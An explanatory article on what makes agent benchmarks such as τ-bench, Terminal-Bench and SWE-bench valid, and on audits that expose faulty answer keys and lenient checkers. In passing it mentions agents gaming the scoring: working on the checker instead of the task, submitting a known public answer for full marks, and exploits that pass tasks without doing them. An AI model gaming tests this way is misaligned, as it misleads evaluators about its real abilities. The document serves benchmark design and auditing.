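# Validity, difficulty and coverage as criteria for the quality of agent benchmarks

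## How an agent task is set up and scored, and the three criteria

An agent benchmark is a set of tasks for testing tool-using agents, which are AI systems that act as well as produce text. In each run, a language model receives a request, calls functions that look up or change records in a simulated world, and continues until the conversation ends. A program then checks whether the run succeeded. The benchmark score is the share of successful runs, and people use it to compare agents.

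The usefulness of such a score depends on the quality of the tasks. *A Matter of TASTE* (Keren, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) proposes three criteria: each task should be valid, the set as a whole should distinguish strong agents from weak ones, and it should cover different procedures rather than repeat a few. The exact definitions depend on how a task works. A convenient example is τ-bench (tau stands for "tool-agent-user"), a customer-service benchmark that the company Sierra released in June 2024.

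### The parts of a task

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) simulates two businesses, an online shop and an airline. The airline has records of 500 users, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations. The agent cannot open these records directly, but it has 13 tools, each a small Python function. To make a tool call, the model outputs a tool's name and arguments, for instance `search_direct_flight` with an origin, a destination and a date. The software then runs the function and returns the result to the model as text.

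Five of the airline tools only read data, such as a customer's profile, a reservation, a list of airports or flight search results. Six write, changing the database by booking, cancelling or altering a reservation or sending a travel certificate. The remaining two, a calculator and a handover to a human, do neither. Mistakes with write tools reduce the odds of success far more than mistakes with other tools. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compared failed and successful runs on τ-bench with a reference run, counting the surplus or missing write calls and other calls in each. For Claude Sonnet 4 on the airline tasks, each surplus or missing write call cut the odds of success by 96%, and each surplus or missing call of another kind cut them by 19%. Part of that gap comes from the scoring, because the score depends on the database, which a surplus lookup cannot change.

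The agent also receives a policy, a text document with the rules of the business. At the airline, a booking may use at most one travel certificate, nobody can change the flights on a basic economy ticket, and the agent must list the details and get an explicit "yes" before it changes the database. The tools enforce only some of these rules. They return an error if a payment method is missing from the customer's profile, but the agent has to work out the free baggage allowance itself from membership tier and cabin class. When Yao and colleagues removed the policy from the prompt of gpt-4o, the strongest model they tested, its airline success rate fell by 22 percentage points. In the shop, where common sense covers most of the rules, it fell by about 4.

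A second language model, the simulated user, plays the customer. It has an instruction that is hidden from the agent, and it has no access to the agent's tool calls. It ends the episode by emitting a stop marker. Because it samples its wording anew in each run, two runs of the same task can produce quite different conversations.

A task consists of a starting state of the simulated world, an instruction, and a rule for deciding success. A program called the checker applies that rule to decide whether a run passes.

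### One booking, from database to score

In one airline task, the customer is Mia Li. Her profile in the starting database lists gold membership, two credit cards, and two travel certificates, worth $100 and $250. According to the instruction, Li wants the cheapest one-way economy trip from New York to Seattle on May 20, leaving no earlier than 11 a.m. She prefers a direct flight but will accept one stop. She has three bags, wants no insurance, and would like to pay with both certificates. If she can use only one, she wants to use the larger and put the rest on the card ending in 7447.

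Yao and colleagues print a complete run by gpt-4o, which made four tool calls. It read the user's profile, then searched for direct flights and found two, at 1 a.m. and 6 a.m., both too early. It then searched for one-stop routes and found four through Atlanta. Two of these left in the evening, at total prices of $255 and $261. The simulated user chose the cheaper one and asked to pay with both certificates. The agent explained that the policy permits only one, and proposed charging $250 to the certificate and $5 to the card. Gold members in economy check three bags free, so there were no paid bags. After the user said yes, the agent called `book_reservation`, its only write.

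The reference solution, which is the task author's own solution, is that one booking call with the same arguments. Running it on the starting database produces the target state, and an agent's run passes if it leaves its database in that same state. Keren and colleagues call this final-state evaluation. Some tasks also check what the agent tells the customer. In one shop task, for example, the replies must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. A run on such a task must meet both conditions, and there is no partial credit.

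The rule doesn't restrict how the agent reaches the final state. An agent could search the one-stop flights first, skip the direct ones, read the profile twice, or ask its questions in another order, and the run would still be correct if it produced the same new reservation. A run fails if it books the $261 itinerary or charges the $5 to the other credit card.

Yao and colleagues acknowledge that, because scoring ignores the route, an agent can break the policy by booking without asking for confirmation and still reach the target state. If obeying the policy is part of the task, that is a false pass, a run that scores as a success without doing the task. Having a single target state also means that the instruction must settle every choice that could affect the database. If it had not specified which card to use, two equally good runs could have ended in different states, and one would have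 failed. To catch such gaps, the τ-bench team ran a gpt-4-turbo agent on each draft instruction, read the transcript, and edited the instruction until they saw no ambiguity. They also ran every shop task more than 40 times and inspected those with little or no success.

### Repeated runs and pass^k

Since runs of one task differ, a single success may be luck. Yao and colleagues therefore introduced pass^k ("pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k independent runs of the same task, averaged over tasks. If an agent has made n runs of a task and c of them succeeded, the estimate for that task is

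C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k runs out of n. It is the fraction of all possible groups of k runs in which every run succeeded. With k = 1 this is the ordinary success rate, c/n.

Take two invented agents, each with four runs on each of three tasks.

| | Successes per task | pass^1 | pass^2 | pass^4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 4, 3, 2 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.33 |
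| Agent B | 4, 4, 1 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

For agent A, pass^2 is the mean of 6/6, 3/6 and 1/6. Both agents succeed in nine of twelve runs, but agent B is dependable on two tasks and poor at the third, while agent A is dependable on only one. This difference would matter to a company that wants to hand over part of its work. The older metric pass@k, common in code generation, is the chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, so it rises as k increases, while pass^k falls.

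On the shop tasks, gpt-4o had a pass^1 of 61% and a pass^8 of just under 25%. If it had had a 61% chance of success on every task, its pass^8 would have been only 2%, so it must have solved some tasks nearly every time and failed others often.

### The τ-bench family

The 2024 release had 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, and gpt-4o, the best model at the time, solved 35% of the airline tasks. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom domain in which the simulated user has tools too. The motive, according to Sierra's announcement, *τ²-bench*, was that in technical support the agent can reset something in the back end, but the customer still has to reboot the phone. Having to guide the user lowered success by 18 points for gpt-4.1 and 25 for o4-mini, compared with a mode in which the agent controlled everything.

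The telecom tasks are also built differently. Each fault comes with functions that create it (such as switching on airplane mode), functions that repair it, and assertions that hold once it is gone. Combining faults yielded 2,285 tasks, of which the benchmark uses 114. A program confirms that the assertions hold only after all the repairs. The checker tests only these assertions, so the final state does not have to match a reference copy in every field. Giving the simulated user a phone with a fixed set of controls also reduces its errors. Human annotators found errors by the user model in 16% of telecom conversations, compared with 40% in retail and 47% in airline. Most were harmless, but they made the task impossible in 6% of telecom, 12% of retail and 13% of airline conversations.

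In December 2025, Cuadron and colleagues at Amazon released τ-Bench Verified, a version of the retail and airline tasks with corrected reference solutions and clearer instructions. Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, released in March 2026, added voice conversations and adopted many of these fixes, along with others from outside contributors, including Anthropic. EvalScope's *tau3 bench* lists more than 75 task fixes in the release, across airline, retail and a new banking domain. The banking domain has 97 tasks, in which the agent must find the relevant rules, and often the tools themselves, in a collection of 698 documents. This brings the number of text tasks to 375, according to Harbor's *tau3-bench* (2026). At launch, the best model on the banking tasks, GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, solved about 25% of them, and 40% when it was given exactly the documents it needed.

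### The three criteria

Keren and colleagues define a valid task as one that is verifiable and correct. A task is verifiable if a program can check success without anyone's judgement. It is correct if the target state is faithful to the task, so that an agent can reach it from the given starting state with a user who follows the given instruction. The target must also follow from the instruction and the starting state, because an ambiguous instruction can leave several equally good alternatives reachable too. An airline task in the original τ-bench does not meet this requirement. Its policy allows a certificate for a delayed flight only after the agent has changed or cancelled the reservation. The customer wants neither, yet the reference solution sends a $150 certificate. An agent that obeys the policy therefore does the task correctly but is scored as failing, which is called a false fail.

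The second criterion is called difficulty, but "separation" is more exact, because it requires tasks to "meaningfully differentiate between capability levels". A benchmark can't rank agents if they all fail every task. It also stops ranking the best agents once they all score near the highest achievable score, at which point it is saturated. The telecom tasks of τ²-bench are close to that point. Inspect Evals' *Tau2*, a reimplementation in a UK government code library, reports 93.9% for GPT-5 with a standard error of 2.3 points, compared with 95.8% for the same model on the public leaderboard. With that much error, a two-point lead would not reliably separate a rival model from GPT-5. AIMS's *tau2-bench*, a page in a Stanford lab's collection of benchmark data, lists the whole benchmark as saturated.

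Difficulty in the everyday sense produces separation, and Keren and colleagues trace it to two sources. Structural difficulty comes from features of the procedure itself, such as its length and its share of write calls. Interaction difficulty comes from vague instructions, misleading records or an uncooperative user.

Coverage, the third criterion, concerns the range of procedures in a benchmark. Its unit is the gold tool sequence, the ordered list of tool names in the reference solution, without their arguments. Two tasks that cancel different reservations for different customers in the same steps have the same sequence, even if they are worded very differently. A benchmark has good coverage if its sequences differ in structure. Keren and colleagues add that the sequences should reflect common patterns of tool use, not arbitrary combinations, which somewhat conflicts with seeking variety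 for its own sake. The 50 airline tasks of τ-Bench Verified contain only 30 distinct gold sequences, so 20 tasks repeat a procedure already in the set.

Validity is a property of a single task and can be established without considering any other task. A benchmark is valid to the extent that its tasks are. Coverage is a property of a set of tasks, so a duplicate task may be flawless and still add nothing. Separation is also a property of the set, but it depends on which agents are tested as well. On the same 114 telecom tasks, gpt-4.1 scored 34% in mid-2025 and GPT-5 scores about 95%, so the benchmark lost its ability to separate the strongest agents without any change to its tasks.

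### Construct validity, and what the list leaves out

"Validity" has an older and wider meaning in the theory of testing. Psychologists say a test has construct validity when its score reflects the trait it is meant to measure, such as personality or intelligence, which nobody can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, apply the idea to language models and define it as the degree to which a benchmark score supports claims about the phenomenon in question. They had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks and found that 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of construct validity.

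The three criteria cover part of this ground. Keren and colleagues use "validity" much more narrowly, to mean having a correct answer key. Coverage resembles what test theorists call content validity, which is whether the tasks represent all important aspects of the ability, but coverage considers only the order of the tools. Separation has no direct counterpart, and differs from "discriminant validity" despite the similar-sounding name. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), following a 1955 paper by Cronbach and Meehl, pairs discriminant validity with convergent validity. Scores on several tests of mathematical reasoning should agree with each other (convergent validity) and agree less with scores on tests of something else (discriminant validity).

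A benchmark could therefore meet all three criteria and still not measure what its name suggests. In December 2025 the maintainers of a Princeton leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, withdrew one agent's results because its built-in examples contained tasks from the test set. The agent's scores partly reflected this earlier exposure, which no property of the tasks would reveal. A less obvious problem is that scores can depend on which model simulates the user. In Keren and colleagues' own runs on the existing telecom tasks, deepseek-3.1 scored 53% when Gemini 3 Flash played the customer and 80% when GPT-5.2 did, so it is hard to treat either score as a measurement of the agent alone.

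The list also omits practical qualities of a benchmark, such as cost and reproducibility. According to Inspect Evals, GPT-5 nano, a small model, may use about 60 million tokens on the airline tasks. The same page reports a score of 58% for GPT-5 on those tasks, compared with 62.5% on the public leaderboard, a difference well within its standard error of 7 points. Its banking results are not comparable with the leaderboard because its agents search the documents differently. Bean and colleagues likewise treat cost and reproducibility as problems separate from construct validity, with their own remedies.

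The three criteria also leave out how realistic the setting is, although coverage includes how common a procedure is. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Results from the voice version of τ³-bench show how much the setting can matter. Sierra reports that text agents with reasoning solve about 85% of the tasks, while voice agents solve 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% when there is background noise and the simulated callers have accents and often interrupt.

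## What makes a task valid, and the defects found in published benchmarks

Keren and colleagues require a valid task to be verifiable and correct, which mainly concerns its answer key. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave an earlier, stricter definition in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, which requires both task validity and outcome validity. Task validity means that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability the benchmark is supposed to measure. Outcome validity means that a run passes if and only if the agent completed the task.

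### How the two definitions line up

Each equivalence contains two conditions, and published benchmarks have broken all four.

| Condition in Zhu and colleagues' definition | A defect that breaks it | Does Keren and colleagues' definition cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| An agent with the ability can do the task | The instruction omits something necessary, or a website has gone | Yes, under correctness |
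| Only an agent with the ability can do the task | The solution is public, or easy to guess | No |
| A run that does the task passes | The key is wrong, or accepts one of several good outcomes | Yes, under correctness |
| Only a run that does the task passes | The tests are too weak | Barely: a check must exist, but it need not be strict |

Correctness thus covers cases in which a good agent loses points it deserved, but mostly leaves out cases in which an agent gains points it didn't earn. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, describe a task that asks for a sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any input in order. The task text mentions that an optimal network with 60 comparators is publicly documented. The agent submitted that network, with no sign in the log of any search of its own, and received full marks. The answer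 is right and a program can check it, so the task is valid in the narrow sense, but the score is not evidence of whether the agent can discover an algorithm. The same problem arises with leaked test tasks, like those that led to the withdrawal of an agent's results on *TAU-bench Airline*, and with deliberate gaming, in which an agent works on the scoring procedure instead of the task. For all such cases, Shao and colleagues require that the ability a task is meant to measure remain necessary for success.

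The wider definition has weak points too. It requires someone to name the ability being tested, but a single airline task draws on several, including reading a policy, searching, doing arithmetic and keeping a conversation on course. Under this definition, an agent also either has the ability or lacks it, which fits badly with an agent that succeeds in two runs out of four. Correctness is easier to settle, because reading the task is usually enough. The border between task validity and outcome validity is also blurred. Zhu and colleagues describe their best-known finding, about an agent that does nothing, as a failure of task validity in their introduction and as a breach of the outcome checks in their results.

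### The Agentic Benchmark Checklist

Zhu and colleagues turned their two conditions into the three-part Agentic Benchmark Checklist, drawing on 17 prominent benchmarks, earlier bug reports and their own experience building benchmarks.

Ten items concern task validity. Some cover tools. The prompt should state which software versions to use, outside services should stay available, and the evaluation should stop if those services fail. Others cover the environment, which should start clean for every task, keep the answers out of the agent's reach, and stay frozen after release. The rest cover the task itself. Its author should verify the answer key and the set-up, supply an automatic solution where possible, and investigate odd pilot results, such as agents that fail easy tasks or pass only hard ones.

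The items on outcome validity depend on what the agent produces. If it produces a text answer, the checker should accept equivalent wordings and shouldn't reward an agent for listing every possible answer. If a language model is used as a judge, there should be evidence that it judges accurately. If the agent writes code, the tests need adequate coverage and must give the same result each time. If the evaluation checks the final state of the environment, the key should include every state that a successful run could produce, the check should also cover parts of the environment that the agent should leave alone, and the target state should be complex enough that a trivial change can't produce it.

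Thirteen further items cover reporting. Under these, benchmark developers should release data and code, protect against contamination, estimate how much any known flaw matters, report statistical significance, and compare results with simple baselines. Contamination is listed under reporting, although a memorised solution violates task validity by definition.

Zhu and colleagues applied the list to ten benchmarks and found outcome flaws in seven, task flaws in seven and reporting shortcomings in all ten. Eight were published without any acknowledgement of weaknesses in their design. These counts show that flaws are common among well-known benchmarks, but they don't measure how much damage the flaws do. One failed item can be trivial or can ruin a benchmark, so the measured effects are more informative.

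KernelBench tests whether agents can write fast programs for graphics processors. Its checker compares each program with a reference implementation on random inputs. These inputs varied in their numbers but not in their shape or memory layout, so programs that break on other shapes still passed. Re-examination showed that the benchmark had overstated the share of correct programs by 31 percentage points. WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, overstated performance by 1.4–5.2%. Its string matching accepted responses that included irrelevant material around the right answer, and its judge accepted an empty reply where the expected answer was "N/A".

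OSWorld instead understated a leading open-source agent's performance by 28 points, because changes to websites since its release had broken 13 of the 46 tasks in its Chrome section. On SWE-Lancer, a set of freelance programming jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of the jobs, because the tests were poorly isolated. The 100% figure is the most that an exploit could gain, and isn't evidence that any published score was inflated by that much. The KernelBench figure, by contrast, comes from programs that agents had written.

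Even a low rate of false passes can make many leaderboard rankings wrong. SWE-bench Verified gives agents real bug reports and runs unit tests on their patches. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work that found wrong patches passed the tests on 5.2% of the benchmark's tasks, which made 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions incorrect.

The checklist also helped repair CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in web applications. One of the benchmark's checks counted a trace in a log as proof that an attack had worked, which overstated performance by 32.5%. Agents could also trigger another success signal without compromising the application, and fixing this flaw cut success rates by 10%. Cybersecurity experts confirmed that the repairs reduced the overstatement by 33 percentage points overall.

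### An agent that does nothing

In some τ-bench tasks, the customer asks for something the agent should refuse, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The correct final database is then identical to the starting one, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. Zhu and colleagues found that such tasks make up 38% of the airline set and 6% of the retail set, which means the empty agent beats gpt-4o's 35% in airline. A few more tasks (2% in airline, 3.6% in retail) are graded by checking the replies for a piece of database text, and an agent that recites the whole database would pass those.

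An agent that sends only empty replies scores 38% on the airline tasks, so the scale has no meaningful zero. On the tasks such an agent passes, a pass could come from a reasoned refusal or from a crash. Those passes can still be earned, since an agent that reads the policy, hears the customer out and declines has done the task. GPT-4o was certainly not idle, and it scored 35% overall, so it must have failed some of the tasks that an empty reply passes.

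The problem has persisted through several revisions. *Veritas* (2026) reports that the reference solutions of 24 airline tasks in τ²-Bench now make no change to the database. On 23 of them, the checker also requires no particular information in the replies, so an agent that does nothing still earns full marks. This is slightly more than the original 19 tasks (38%). Corrections to the answer keys may partly explain the increase, since several replace an unwarranted certificate or cancellation with no write call.

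Empty replies can also distort a score when runs are averaged. *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese version of τ-bench, reports that the τ-bench software treats empty replies and malformed tool calls as infrastructure errors, retries them up to three times, and then leaves the run out of the average. Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model, ended 75 of its 150 airline runs with an empty reply and scored 93.3%, the highest of the eleven models compared. When Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, its score fell to 28.7%, the lowest. GPT-5.6 Sol's score changed little, from 85.3% to 87.3%. Inspecting the tasks would not have revealed this error, because it is in the software that computes the score.

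### Correcting τ-bench

The airline and retail tasks of τ-bench are probably the most thoroughly corrected in the field, and they show how wrong answer keys affect scores. Cuadron and colleagues checked every task by hand for τ-Bench Verified. They concluded that errors had capped achievable scores at roughly 70% in airline and 92% in retail, and judged 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 retail instructions to be underspecified.

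Some reference solutions were wrong. In one retail task, the customer wants to exchange an item for the cheapest version, but the reference solution exchanges it for the identical item, which the shop's policy forbids. In an airline task, the instruction specifies the names Raj and Liam, but the reference bookings use Aarav and Evelyn. Another reference solution charges for two bags that should be free.

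Other keys were too narrow. A customer who asked for the second-cheapest flight could have two equally good choices, only one of which matched the key. When a shop customer cancels an order, the database records a reason, and a run could fail for entering "ordered by mistake" instead of the key's "no longer needed", though either was acceptable.

The list of corrections somewhat overstates the number of false fails. One airline entry only deletes flight searches and a calculation from the reference solution, and one retail entry only deletes a calculation. Those steps could not have made a good run fail under final-state evaluation.

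Cuadron and colleagues ran three models on both versions, with Claude Sonnet 4 as the simulated user, and averaged three runs (success rates in %):

| | Airline, original | Airline, corrected | Retail, original | Retail, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (medium reasoning) | 45.3 | 78.9 | 77.1 | 81.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 | 73.3 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 49.3 | 58.5 | 64.3 | 66.9 |

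On the original airline tasks, the three models scored within six points of each other, with GPT-5 last. On the corrected tasks, GPT-5 came first, 20 points ahead of Qwen3. With only 50 tasks, the original order could easily have been chance, but much of the complaint is that the defects hid a real difference between the models.

Better keys explain only part of the gain. If 30% of the tasks were impossible to pass, repairing them could add at most 30 points, but GPT-5 gained almost 34. Clearer instructions, or luck, must account for the rest. Cuadron and colleagues lengthened many instructions while correcting the keys, and they report no run that separates the two changes.

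*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), by a group at Princeton, removes faulty tasks instead of fixing them. It covers 15 models, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and drops the 24 airline tasks that Cuadron and colleagues had faulted, leaving 26. The reasons listed in *τ-bench (airline, clean)* include expected values of the wrong data type, certificates issued when the required preconditions weren't met, and dates already in the past, which made the requested action impossible. Accuracy ranges from 21.3% to 58.8% on the leaderboard for all 50 tasks, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, and from 32.1% to 83.1% on the remaining 26.

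Most agents' calibration (the match between confidence and success) also improved once the tasks with wrong answer keys were removed. An agent that solves such a task and reports high confidence is marked wrong, so it looks overconfident. Consistency between runs didn't reliably improve, probably because a wrong key tends to fail an agent every time, which counts as consistent. But removing tasks makes scores coarser, because each of the remaining 26 is worth almost four percentage points.

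The March 2026 τ³-Bench release made at least 75 task fixes and left 29 of the 50 airline tasks different from their τ² versions, so results from before and after the release are not comparable. *When Should an Agent Refresh?* (2026) documents that the release edited reference solutions and user instructions but kept the same task identifiers, which therefore don't show that a task has changed. The release also changed the scoring of 112 retail tasks to include statements judged by a language model, though only 40 of these tasks contain such statements.

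Even so, Yano and colleagues found that about 10% of the airline and retail tasks were still unsolvable or left matching the answer key to chance, for instance because the instruction didn't say which payment card to use. On the six airline tasks they repaired, the success rate rose from 27.8% to 77.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 33.3% to 77.8% for GLM-5.2, a strong open model. Weak models gained little or nothing, presumably because the tasks were too hard for them even when repaired. The repaired tasks are in Japanese and the originals in English, but language is unlikely to explain the rise, since GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM-5.2 both did somewhat worse in Japanese on the airline tasks that needed no repair.

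### When the policy has two readings

Carelessness is not the only cause of wrong answer keys. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (Cao, 2026) distinguishes annotation conflicts, where no reading of the policy supports the key, from loopholes, where the policy is ambiguous or does not address the case and the key reflects one of several defensible readings.

The delayed-flight certificate shows that it can be hard to tell a wrong key from an ambiguous policy. Cuadron and colleagues call the key wrong, while Cao considers the clause about a prior change or cancellation ambiguous and the key a lenient reading of it. The agents' results are consistent with Cuadron's reading: GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral Large 3 passed only one of 24 total runs on the two tasks that depend on this clause. Either way, the tasks are invalid, because the target doesn't follow from the information given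 to the agent and the user. The disagreement matters for the repair, since a wrong key has to be replaced, while an ambiguous clause needs a clearer policy or a checker that accepts more than one outcome.

Cao found 15 ambiguous points in the airline policy, affecting seven of the 50 tasks. One concerns basic economy tickets. Customers may not change flights on these tickets, but they may upgrade the cabin, and passengers in higher cabins may change flights. The policy doesn't say whether a customer may upgrade and then change flights. The τ³ revisions altered all seven tasks but not the policy text, so anyone writing a new task about basic economy will still have to guess. Cao reports that two revised tasks that depend on this question contradict each other, with one permitting a flight change after an upgrade and the other refusing it.

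These seven tasks seem to lower the best agent's score most. GPT-5 passed 32.1% of its runs on them and 64.5% on the others, while Kimi and Mistral each scored only about five points lower on them. Cao argues that if the tasks were merely hard, the strongest model's score would have dropped least. The raw counts are close to a tie, with GPT-5 passing 9 of its 28 runs, Kimi 12 and Mistral 10. This suggests a simpler description, that ability made no visible difference on these tasks and so the strongest model's score dropped most. Without these tasks, GPT-5's lead over Kimi grows from 12.5 to 16.2 points.

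The shop's policy is also ambiguous in places, but this caused no problems. For example, it doesn't specify whether a customer can cancel an order after modifying it. Modifying an order changes its status, and the tools then reject any further changes. The airline's tools leave more of the rules to the agent and, according to its policy, don't check eligibility for cancellation or compensation. So whether an unclear sentence in the policy makes a task invalid depends partly on the tools.

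### False fails in other benchmarks

Wrong verdicts occur in benchmarks for computer-use agents as well as in dialogues with a simulated customer. These agents operate a browser or a desktop through its ordinary interface, and their checkers usually inspect a web address, a page element or the final state of the machine. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 published runs from five benchmarks, all recorded as failures. Two language models judged every run from its actions and screenshots. Two groups of people then reviewed 104 of the runs, including all those on which the models disagreed.

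Of the 150 verdicts, 23 were wrong (15.3%, 95% confidence interval 10.4–22.0%). In 16 cases the checker rejected the result although the agent had done the task, and in seven the task was broken. Five more cases were unclear.

The defects varied with the kind of checker. WebArena, which relies heavily on matching answers, had five false fails in 23 runs. In one, the agent correctly listed the five single-book recommendations among the top ten posts of a forum. AssistantBench agents work on the open web, where obstacles such as dead search engines and CAPTCHA walls caused five of the 23 failures. OSWorld had eight false fails and two broken tasks in 57 runs. In one of its tasks, the agent must show the battery percentage on a virtual machine that has no battery. WorkArena, which checks specific records in business software, had no wrong verdicts in 24 runs, though 24 runs are too few to rule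 out an error rate of 10%.

These are shares of failures, not of all runs. At the overall rate, an agent that passes 60% of its tasks would lose about six percentage points to wrong verdicts. The share of failures that are wrong verdicts should grow as agents improve, because genuine failures become rarer but the broken tasks remain. Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their audit doesn't show how many passes were false or whether the benchmarks understate performance on balance.

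Similar faults appear in benchmarks of simulated office work. *WorkBench Revisited* (2026) describes 56 tasks in which an agent could draw the right chart from the right data and still fail because the name of the saved file contained a different end date. In another task, the agent was told to postpone a meeting by two hours, which would have made it end at 6:30 p.m. The instructions prohibited meetings from ending after 6 p.m., but the checker failed any agent that followed this rule.

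In Terminal-Bench, agents work through a command line. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Linderman and Re, 2026) reports defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in version 2.0. It lists 16 mismatches between instruction and tests, 12 tasks that had drifted since release, and eight problems with the environment, with some tasks in more than one group. In one mismatch, the instruction asked for a PostgreSQL query, but the tests expected the output of Spark SQL, a different database system. Terminal-Bench (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code, scored 12.1% higher on the corrected version, the largest gain among the agents shown, and that each task in that version was solved by at least one agent.

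Faults in the environment can change a score even when the task's text has no errors. The company Z.ai had earlier repaired the software images in which the tasks run, for example by installing a utility whose absence crashed the agent. These repairs alone raised Claude Opus 4.5's score from 52.4% to 57.9%. A task that works in one environment can also fail in another. *Veritas* ran the reference solutions of the later Terminal-Bench 4.0 in a different environment, and 22 of 66 failed their tasks' tests.

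These repairs barely changed the ranking, unlike the τ-bench corrections. The rank correlation between the old and new scores was 0.958 across 19 agents, which is reassuring for anyone who uses the benchmark only to rank agents. But because these agents differ widely in ability, the correlation can stay high even if a few neighbours at the top change places, and the three τ-bench models were already close together before the corrections.

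When a task's instruction and tests disagree, either can be changed. Z.ai rewrote the instruction to state what the tests check. The Terminal-Bench team more often loosened the tests to accept any correct solution, reasoning that stating what the tests check gives away part of the answer. By that reasoning, the longer instructions in τ-Bench Verified probably made the airline tasks easier as well as less ambiguous.

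## Tests that expose invalid tasks

Many of the defects in τ-bench and Terminal-Bench were discovered only after researchers had published scores on the faulty tasks. Benchmark developers can find many such defects before release. The tests that take the least effort only execute code, while those that take the most require an expert to read each task. These tests detect different defects, so a task that passes the automated ones may still be invalid.

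### Doing nothing, and replaying the reference solution

The simplest test is to give the checker a run in which the agent did nothing. If that run passes, the checker can't distinguish a completed task from one the agent never attempted. Zhu and colleagues found that such runs passed 38% of airline tasks. When the right response is a refusal, the remedy is to also check what the agent tells the customer.

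A do-nothing run can't expose a checker that requires some change but doesn't verify that the change is correct. *Veritas* reports do-nothing runs on 72 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4.0 and TB-Science, a related set of scientific workflows. The checkers for all 72 tasks rejected these runs, but nine accepted wrong output in a later test.

Replaying the reference solution takes little more effort. A script runs the author's solution in a fresh environment and passes the result to the checker. If the checker rejects it, the solution, the checker or the environment is broken. Repeating the replay also exposes unstable verdicts. On DeepSWE, a set of long programming tasks, four of the 113 reference solutions did not get full marks, and three others got different verdicts across three runs.

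A failed replay doesn't show which part is at fault. *Veritas* therefore treats the 22 failures on Terminal-Bench 4.0, and another 11 tasks that gave no verdict or would not build, as problems with its own set-up rather than defects in the benchmark.

Replay is least informative in benchmarks like τ-bench, where the checker gets its target state by running the reference solution. The reference then passes whenever its calls execute, even if it is wrong. For example, the reference solution that books for Aarav and Evelyn instead of Raj and Liam would pass every time. Replay is more informative when the author wrote the checks separately from the solution, as in Terminal-Bench.

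These tests need little code. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a pipeline that audits three benchmarks without calling a language model. The pipeline replays τ-bench's released scoring function and runs the checker of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a test of whether models produce correct function calls. The code shared across the benchmarks is about 1,000 lines, and τ-bench needed only 196 more.

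### Near-miss solutions

A stricter test gives the checker solutions that are almost right. *Veritas* mainly describes a system that writes checkers automatically, but it first had to establish which official verdicts were reliable. For each τ²-bench task, it created near-misses, which should fail, by removing one step from the reference solution or changing one argument to a neighbouring value. It also created equivalents, which should pass, by adding something harmless such as an extra lookup. A checker is too lenient if it accepts a near-miss and too strict if it rejects an equivalent.

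On 89 of 146 airline and banking tasks, the checker judged every candidate correctly. On another 33, it rejected the do-nothing run but accepted at least one near-miss. It caught an average of only 53% of the near-misses on those 33 tasks, so an agent that skipped a required step had a roughly even chance of passing. The other 24 are the airline tasks whose reference solution changes nothing.

No task rejected an equivalent solution, but a checker that compares databases could hardly fail this part of the test, because an extra lookup can't alter a database. This part also misses the more common kind of strictness, in which the customer would be equally happy with two flights but the answer key contains only one.

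In Terminal-Bench the reference solution is a script, so the alterations were cruder. They included cutting off the last quarter of the script, multiplying a number in the output by 1.1, deleting a record, flipping a comparison in the source code and emptying a file. These changes produced 133 altered solutions across 33 tasks, and the official tests accepted 44 of them.

The tests accepted a third of the altered solutions, but 34 of these 44 met every requirement. Fifteen were identical in effect to the reference, for example because the cut had removed only a line that prints a message, and hand review found another 19 that were correct. The remaining ten were wrong and belonged to six tasks. On TB-Science, the tests accepted 46 of 146 altered solutions, and five of those 46 were wrong. The raw acceptance rate is therefore not very informative until someone has confirmed that the altered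 solutions are wrong, which takes most of the effort. Six is also a minimum for the number of tasks whose tests accept wrong solutions, because the alterations were generic and did not target weak points in each checker's code.

The number of defects a tester finds depends on how many nearly correct solutions they try. On DeepSWE, *Veritas* removed one block of changes at a time from each reference patch, and 36 of 106 tasks gave full marks to at least one incomplete patch. On SWE-bench Verified, it tried only one patch per task, with a single line missing, and found no task that reliably accepted it. The known rate of weak tests on that benchmark, 5.2% of tasks, would imply about seven tasks with weak tests in the sample of 140, so removing one line was evidently too weak a check to find them.

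Equivalent answers are more useful as a test when a language model does the grading. MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of 500 tool-use tasks, uses a single model as its judge. The judge rejected a correct paraphrase of the reference answer on 47 tasks and gave different verdicts on identical input on 72. The judge's prompt allows numbers to be off by 5%, but it failed answers that were 4% off on 100 tasks and passed answers that were 6% off on 40.

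Some benchmark developers now run such tests on their own checkers. Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested the checkers for *DOCOPS*, a benchmark of edits to office documents, by making 180 deliberate alterations to 36 correct outputs. The checkers caught 174. A person also judged 128 sampled verdicts and agreed with 122. The other six were three false passes and three false fails, and the altered outputs alone would not have revealed the false fails.

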